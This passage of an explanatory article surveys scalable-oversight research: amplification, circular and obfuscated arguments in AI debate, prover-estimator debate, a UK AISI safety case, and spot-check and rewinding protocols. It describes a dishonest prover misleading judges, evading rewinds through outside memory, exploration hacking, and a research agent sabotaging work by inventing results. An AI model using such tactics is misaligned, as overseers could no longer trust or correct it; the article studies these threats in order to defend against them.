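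Someone else in the thread suggested following up some of the model's subanswers instead of trusting them all. This would catch a wrong subanswer that rests on something people can check. But in the 100 + 100 circle, following up one question only leads to the other.

Hubinger also replied that a later argument could correct a misleading one. The adversary might mislead the person by saying it picked two numbers at random from a list of 100 and got 20 and 30, so the total must be about 2,500, when it had really picked two of the largest and the total is about 1,000. The later argument might even cite the predictor's own answer to whether the person should believe the earlier one. That answer would be another prediction the person can't verify, and it could be part of a circle too.

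Training may also never reach a stable correct answer, even when one exists. In another of Shah's examples, a person wants to know how many of a large number of coins landed heads. The person can look at only one coin at a time and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the adversary always revealed every coin, the predictor would learn to give the true total immediately, and the adversary would get no reward. Shah argued that the adversary would do better to reveal coins only some of the time, so that the predictor stayed uncertain. Hubinger replied that he wanted an adversary that ignored how its own behavior had shaped the predictor, and Shah asked how anyone would train one. Shah expected that amplification, by contrast, would provably reach the true total, because the coin example involves no circular reasoning.

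### Building up from easy questions

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle. A simple program, rather than a person, broke each question down.

One puzzle works like shuffling a deck of up to 64 cards the same way repeatedly. The question might be where the card in position 5 ends up after 20 shuffles. The program asks the model where the card is after 10 shuffles, then where a card starting from that position would be after 10 more. Questions about 10 shuffles lead to questions about 5, then 2, then single shuffles, which the program can look up. The number of shuffles is a rank that falls at each step, so a question can't lead back to itself.

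The model began by answering at random, so its help was useless at first. But the program could work out two or three shuffles without help, and the model learned to copy those answers. With the model's help, the program could then handle four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Correct answers spread from simple cases to harder ones, as Demski later hoped they would in market making. Accuracy fell slightly at each level because each answer depended on several others being right, but it fell much less than in the pessimistic calculation above.

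On all five puzzles, amplification learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that broke questions down, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples with known answers. The engineers also had to make sure that every subquestion came up reasonably often in training, because without the simplest questions the model would have had no basis for answering the harder ones.

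In the shortest-path puzzle, the program asks the model the same question it is trying to answer. The puzzle is a network of one-way links, and the question is which point comes first after x on the shortest route from x to y. The program takes the model's current answer as one candidate and gets another by asking again or choosing a random neighbour of x. It then checks that both candidates are neighbours of x, asks the model for their distances to y, and keeps the closer one. The model's old answer is only a suggestion, and a better neighbour can replace it.

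The model also produces the distances, but the rule for calculating them prevents two wrong answers from supporting each other. The distance from a point to y is one more than the distance from the next point on the route. Suppose the model wrongly sends every route from A through B and every route from B through A. The distance from A would then have to be two more than itself, which is impossible, so the error can't settle into a fixed point unless the model answers "?". In the 100 + 100 circle, any number fits because each person copies the other's answer without adding anything.

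These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn from its own answers when someone has supplied a sound way to break questions down. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people could supply one for real tasks. The experiments also didn't measure what happens when people break questions down in circles. People now often break questions into simpler ones to improve language models' reasoning, although Bottman and Richardson write in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* that the practice still lacks a rigorous mathematical foundation.

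### A circle spread over several rounds of training

In the 100 + 100 example, person 3 never saw the question that person 1 received, so they can't point out the circle as an opponent in a debate could.

Ought describes a possible remedy it calls reflection. A person could ask to see the tree of questions, including the ones above their own, and use further helpers to examine it. Person 3 would then find "What is 100 + 100?" two levels up and know that asking again was pointless. But nobody can look at more than a small part of a large tree. Ought suspects that reasoning about the whole tree in small pieces would be difficult for the same reasons the original problem is.

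Training makes a circular argument even harder to detect. Christiano and colleagues break a question down by only one level in each round, and the finished model answers without subquestions. In one round, the model might learn its answer to 2 × 100 from its answer to 100 + 100. Several rounds later, it might learn its answer to 100 + 100 from its answer to 2 × 100. A person who asked to see the whole tree at either point would see one question and one subquestion, with no repetition.

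Engineers could still find the circle if they kept the records from every round. The system of Christiano and colleagues stored each question with its subquestions and their answers, which is the information needed to draw a claim graph. A computer could search that graph for circles, and engineers could then check that each one had outside support. They would need to recognise questions that differ only in wording. A model can also let one answer influence another without a subquestion being asked, and the graph would not show that influence.

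The same system trained a second model to imitate how questions were broken down, so that the system needed fewer calls to the original program. If humans broke down the questions, that model would also learn their bad habits. For example, if people often answered 100 + 100 by asking for 2 × 100, and 2 × 100 by asking for 100 + 100, the model would repeat this circle far more often than they could.

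### How Ought's software handled a repeated question

Ought's *Patchwork* let people try this kind of question-answering from a command line. A user sees a question, some notes and any earlier subquestions, and can ask another subquestion, change the notes, open a piece of hidden text or reply. The software is built on the assumption that people always do the same thing when they see the same screen, so it records what they did and repeats it automatically to save work.

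This means that a circular question can keep running with no one involved. Suppose one user answers "What is 100 + 100?" by asking for 2 × 100, and another answers that by asking for 100 + 100. The software has now seen both questions, so it repeats the users' responses forever. Ought added a check to prevent these infinite loops, and wrote in its notes on future work that always-decreasing budgets would make the check unnecessary.

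With budgets, the software could reuse far fewer answers, because it would treat the same question with budgets of 50 and 49 as two different screens. Ought considered showing users only a rounded budget, or hiding the budget unless they asked about it.

Either method would stop the software from running forever, but the software still couldn't calculate 100 + 100. Ought saw that the system also needed a way to mark an answer as failed. Otherwise someone further up might receive the question "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

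## Is a finite argument without circles enough to trust the answer?

Suppose the rules work, and every path in an argument ends in a leaf that the judge can check. If every step is valid but the conclusion is false, at least one leaf must be false. The opponent still has to find that leaf, and in some arguments nobody can find it.

After proposing fixes for evasion and shifting definitions, the OpenAI team found in 2020 that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument (Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*). Such an argument is so large that neither debater can find its flaw, even if both know there is one.

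Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds the factors of such numbers efficiently. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks a number X, and gives two reasons: it has no factor below X and no factor above X (leaving aside 1 and the number itself). The honest debater knows that at least one reason is false but doesn't know which. Anyone who could always tell which reason was false could factor the number by repeatedly halving the search range.

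This argument breaks none of the rules against circles. The range shrinks at every split, as in the prime count, and each path ends at a claim that one number doesn't divide RSA-2048, which a judge with a computer can check. The smaller factor lies below the square root, so the argument only has to cover about 10³⁰⁸ numbers, and exactly one of its final claims is false.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that errors in a proof of the test are much easier to find than factors. They were more worried about physics, where, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying.

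### How to leave exactly one claim false

A debater using this method keeps choosing subclaims that sound relevant but that neither debater can settle. Each subclaim should be likely to be true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

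Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. To argue for a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and offers two subclaims: "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false, but only someone who knows whether A is true can say which. The debater then supports "A" using another uncertain statement, B, and supports "if A, then F" using a third, C:

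| Subclaim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B, then A), then A | A and B are both false |
| If C, then (if A, then F) | A and C are both true |
| If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

In every case one of the four subclaims is false, and each is false a quarter of the time. Another round gives eight subclaims, one of them false, and the pattern continues to any depth.

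An opponent who can't locate the false leaf has to choose branches at random. The chance of success then depends only on the size of the tree:

| Splits | Leaves | Chance that one debate finds the false leaf | Debates needed for an even chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1 in 1,000 | 710 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 1 in a million | 727,000 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | About 1 in a billion | 744 million |

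Checking a small sample of leaves hardly helps. Suppose a tree has 20 levels of two-way splits, and so about a million leaves. A judge thinks it equally likely that the tree is sound or that it has one false leaf. If the judge checks 100 random leaves and all are true, the chance that the tree is sound rises from 50% to about 50.002%.

The judge can't reject every large argument either, because honest arguments can be just as large. When the team wrote out honest arguments for two physics questions, each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. At the leaves, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, and the team thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

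Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search could find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. Debaters limited to polynomial time can help the judge solve only problems in the complexity class MA, where a judge who may toss coins can check written evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time. The earlier hope of reaching NEXP depended on debaters with unlimited computing power.

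The evidence comes from a small group of people debating physics. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, the answer was "not systematically".

### Telling a hidden flaw from a circle

At the depth limit, a judge could easily mistake one problem for the other. A circle of forty claims and an obfuscated argument both produce a transcript in which every visible step is valid and the opponent has found no fault. The differences appear only when someone examines more of the argument:

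| Check | Circular argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one path further | It returns to an earlier claim | It reaches a leaf, which is nearly always true |
| Ask for the rank of every claim | At least one step breaks the rule | Every step obeys it |
| Search the full claim graph by computer | The search finds the circle | The search finds nothing wrong |
| Check every leaf | The circle itself has no leaf to check | The check finds the false leaf |

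An opponent who finds a circle can point to two claims that are the same, but an opponent facing an obfuscated argument can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano list looping as a separate problem. If the debater who picks the next subclaim is chosen at random, a dishonest debater can return to the same question on every turn. They suggest charging debaters for choosing the next subclaim, like the fees proposed in the market-making discussion. This stops the loop, but an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would be charged for choices that are only guesses.

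A reader suggested holding another debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. According to the reply, this is the obvious next step, but the reasons for suspecting obfuscation might be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that one approach will get messy but be unable to explain why to a judge.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making a debater write out the whole computation, which may be impractically long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursion but changes the opponent's task. One model, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims and chooses where the debate goes next. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true.

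They first published the protocol in 2025. The main theorem in that version contained an error, which three of them later found and corrected. In the corrected protocol, a debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
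2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination. The result is 1 if that combination makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's score changes by the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability. The change counts for the prover if it named the right direction and against it if it named the wrong one.
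5. The prover picks one of the subclaims, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. When the debate reaches a leaf, a person checks it, and their answer replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Rewards also grow as the debate goes deeper, so an error that a person exposes at a leaf counts the most.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that four steps of a calculation are all correct. Both models know that exactly one is wrong, but neither can tell which. In ordinary debate, an opponent guessing at random would miss the error three times out of four. Here, the estimator can simply be honest about what it doesn't know:

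| Claim under debate | Estimator's probability | Average result of the next check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steps 1 to 4 are all correct | 0% | 0%, because one half must contain the error |
| Steps 1 and 2 are both correct | 50% | 50%, because the error is equally likely to be in either half |
| Step 1 is correct | 75% | 75%, when a person checks step 1 |

The probabilities agree with one another and with the person's check, so the prover can't gain on average by calling any of them too high or too low. The prover also received no reward at the start, because the estimator gave "yes" a probability of zero, and it would have received more by answering "no".

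The estimator can also give dishonest probabilities. If it gives the same probabilities when all four steps are correct, the person will always find step 1 correct, and a prover who said 75% was too low will gain a quarter of a point. If the estimator switches to honest probabilities halfway through, these will contradict its earlier ones, and the prover can gain points from the contradiction instead.

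### Why the levels cannot form a circle

Each claim in the protocol has a level. In the standard way of breaking down a calculation, a level k claim is that 2ᵏ consecutive steps are correct. A level 3 claim covers eight steps and depends on two level 2 claims, each covering four of them. A level 0 claim covers one step and becomes a ground-truth query, which people answer directly. A calculation with about a million steps needs 20 levels.

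Each claim is ranked by the number of steps it covers, which anyone can check. A claim can be supported only by claims about fewer steps. For example, a claim about eight steps can't support a claim about four, so no chain of support can return to its starting point.

For a question without numbered steps, the level might be only a countdown, and a prover could try to alternate between 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8. Under the scoring, this would gain the prover nothing, because the estimator can give both equations the same probability each time, leaving no difference for the consistency checks to reward. When the levels run out, the outcome depends on whether a person can check the last equation.

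### What the theorem says about rewards

The guarantee depends on how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the claim above them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold no matter how the errors depend on one another.

For example, suppose eight out of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. If two of the eight are flawed and really point the other way, only six favour the drug, which is not a majority. If those two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is wrong every time. So ρ is 4, and it would still be 4 if 800 out of 1,200 studies favoured the drug.

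Now suppose the claim is that all twelve studies are sound, and the claim is true. If we make one study wrong at random, each has only a one-in-twelve chance of being wrong, but the claim always becomes false, so ρ is 12. With 1,200 studies, ρ would be 1,200. Claims about a majority can therefore be far more stable than claims that need every part to be true.

For a debate with d levels of decomposition, the theorem has two parts:

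- Completeness: an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim, and the breakdown must be ρ-stable.
- Soundness: for every prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is an allowance for error.

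A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly can earn at most about 60% of what an honest prover is guaranteed. The estimator can make η smaller by doing more computation. Soundness doesn't assume stability. If a prover gives an unstable argument, the estimator can still defeat it, so the protocol may reject a true claim but doesn't reward a false one.

These rewards can be tiny. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest prover is guaranteed 1/4,096 of a point. If η is a tenth of that, the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of about 1.7 billion. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so the theorem suits arguments that have only a few at each step.

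Splitting a calculation in half is not very stable. When both halves are correct, introducing an error into either one makes the whole wrong, so ρ is 2. With 20 levels, the guaranteed reward is about one two-millionth of a point, no better than searching a million leaves at random. This is because, as in the four-step example, an estimator who falsely says that exactly one of a million correct steps is wrong can be only one part in a million away from the truth at the leaf.

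### What the protocol still assumes

The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting any difference the prover could notice between the estimates and the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because it needs the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. Training would have to produce such an estimator some other way.

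There is also a theorem about training. If the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then plays its best reply, any nearly optimal prover will answer almost all questions correctly. But guaranteeing more than 95% correct answers with ρ = 4 and five levels requires that each of the two assumptions about honest arguments fail on at most about one question in 410,000.

The judge may still get an individual debate wrong, because the guarantee covers only average rewards. Some true claims may have only unstable arguments, even when both models know the claims are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, and debate for scientific evidence and other less exact claims. They also say that debaters might hide information in the subclaims they choose. They leave experiments with language models to future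 work.

### A safety case that relies on the protocol

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. This one concerns an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in an offline data centre, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

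The safety case needs four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate doesn't rise once the company puts it to work.
4. The company can tolerate errors at that rate.

Prover-estimator debate mainly supports the second claim. It also helps with the first, because the proof shows that a good estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. UK AISI wrote the sketch before the protocol was published, and presented stability as an assumption that still needed support.

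Much of the first claim also hasn't been shown yet. A model might avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training doesn't reinforce them, a problem known as exploration hacking. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. The sketch also assumes that the human answers at the leaves are good enough, and that ordinary training can find the right strategies in a realistic amount of time.

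UK AISI doesn't think anyone can currently make a strong safety case this way. The overall argument is fairly fragile because it needs all four claims to hold. If each were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four held would be about 66%. The sketch suggests adding separate evidence, such as tests of the agent's behaviour, so that safety doesn't rest on one line of argument.

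*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that research on alignment safety cases has moved away from established practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case helps people reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

### Checking a single untrusted prover

Chen and colleagues replace debate with spot checks that need only one prover, which may be dishonest. Most of their protocols require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result.

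The exact definition allows for questions that depend on earlier answers. Suppose a contract review first asks which country's law applies, then asks 999 questions about the contract under that law. A prover can falsify only the first answer, which is 0.1% of the total, and answer the rest truthfully under the wrong law. If that changes the verdict, the review is not 1%-robust.

Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If 21 people answered the question about the law, a prover would have to falsify 11 of the 1,020 answers, just over 1%, to change the majority.

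The judge's work depends on the version of the protocol. Here, d is the number of levels of questions:

| Version | Oracle queries by the judge | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, checked level by level | About d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors | Provers with unlimited computing power |
| Robust computation, with a cryptographic commitment | About 1/ε | Provers limited to polynomial time |
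| Any computation whose oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Provers limited to polynomial time |

In the cryptographic version, the prover sends a short fingerprint of its full list of questions and answers before the judge picks any to check. A prover with limited computing power can't change an answer afterward and still match the fingerprint. In the polynomial version, one query is enough because two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so checking a random point will very probably expose a false one.

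An obfuscated argument with one decisive false leaf among a million isn't robust, because correcting that leaf changes the result. Spot checks would probably miss it and accept the false answer. Robustness therefore matters more here than stability does in prover-estimator debate, where an unstable argument makes the protocol miss some true answers but doesn't make it accept false ones.

### Why the judge rewinds the prover

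*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work these checks require. The judge controls the machine the prover runs on, so it can save the model's state, question the model as in cross-examination, and then restore the saved state so that the model has no memory of the question.

Suppose a prover claims that two hidden numbers add up to 10, when they are really 3 and 4. In a single conversation, it can answer the judge's first question truthfully and then choose its second answer to make the total 10. If the judge starts with the first number, the prover says 3 and then claims that the second is 7. If the judge starts with the second number, the prover says 4 and then claims that the first is 6.

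If the judge rewinds the prover before each question, the prover can't tell what else the judge has asked, so it needs one answer ready for each number. Two true answers add up to 7, which shows that the claim is false, and any pair that adds up to 10 contains a false answer that the judge may check.

The full protocol applies this to a long computation:

1. The prover works out a record of the whole computation, including an answer to every oracle query, and encodes it so that the judge can verify small parts. It doesn't send the record.
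2. The judge saves the prover's state at this point.
3. Whenever the judge wants to read part of the record, it restores that state and asks for the part.
4. The judge uses these parts to check that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
5. The judge picks some of the oracle queries at random and compares the recorded answers with the oracle's own.

The prover sends further encoded messages during the checks, and the judge reads them the same way. Because each reply depends only on the saved state and the current question, the prover's possible replies form a fixed record, even though the prover hasn't sent it. A false result can pass step 4 only if more than a fraction ε of the oracle answers in that record are wrong, in which case random checks will probably catch at least one. This protects the judge even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and needs no cryptography.

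The protection fails if the prover has any memory that the judge doesn't rewind. In the example with two numbers, a prover could write "the judge asked for the first number, and I said 3" to a file outside the saved state. After the rewind, it could read the file and answer 7 when asked for the second number. Restoring only the model would therefore not be enough for an AI agent with internet access or shared storage. The saved state must also include any random numbers the prover uses.

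### About 76 queries instead of 67 million

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a task based on the handwritten-digit experiment from the original debate paper. The oracle was a classifier that guessed the digit from six pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many views of the same image and checked whether more than half of them supported a particular digit.

The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). At every size, the judge needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle queries, usually about 76. The query count barely changed because the robustness barely changed. A prover would have had to falsify roughly 31% of the answers to change the result, and would then have had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing 76 random checks.

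At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, but the prover took about 60 times as long. This counts saving and restoring the prover as taking no time, which would not be true of a large model.

The test was also easy. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images that were robust at the smallest size and took the views at random, whereas a debater would choose pixels to help its case. They also concede that the judge didn't need a prover. The judge could have sampled about as many views directly and counted the votes to find out what most of the views support. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers or the computation does more than count, and the experiment included neither.
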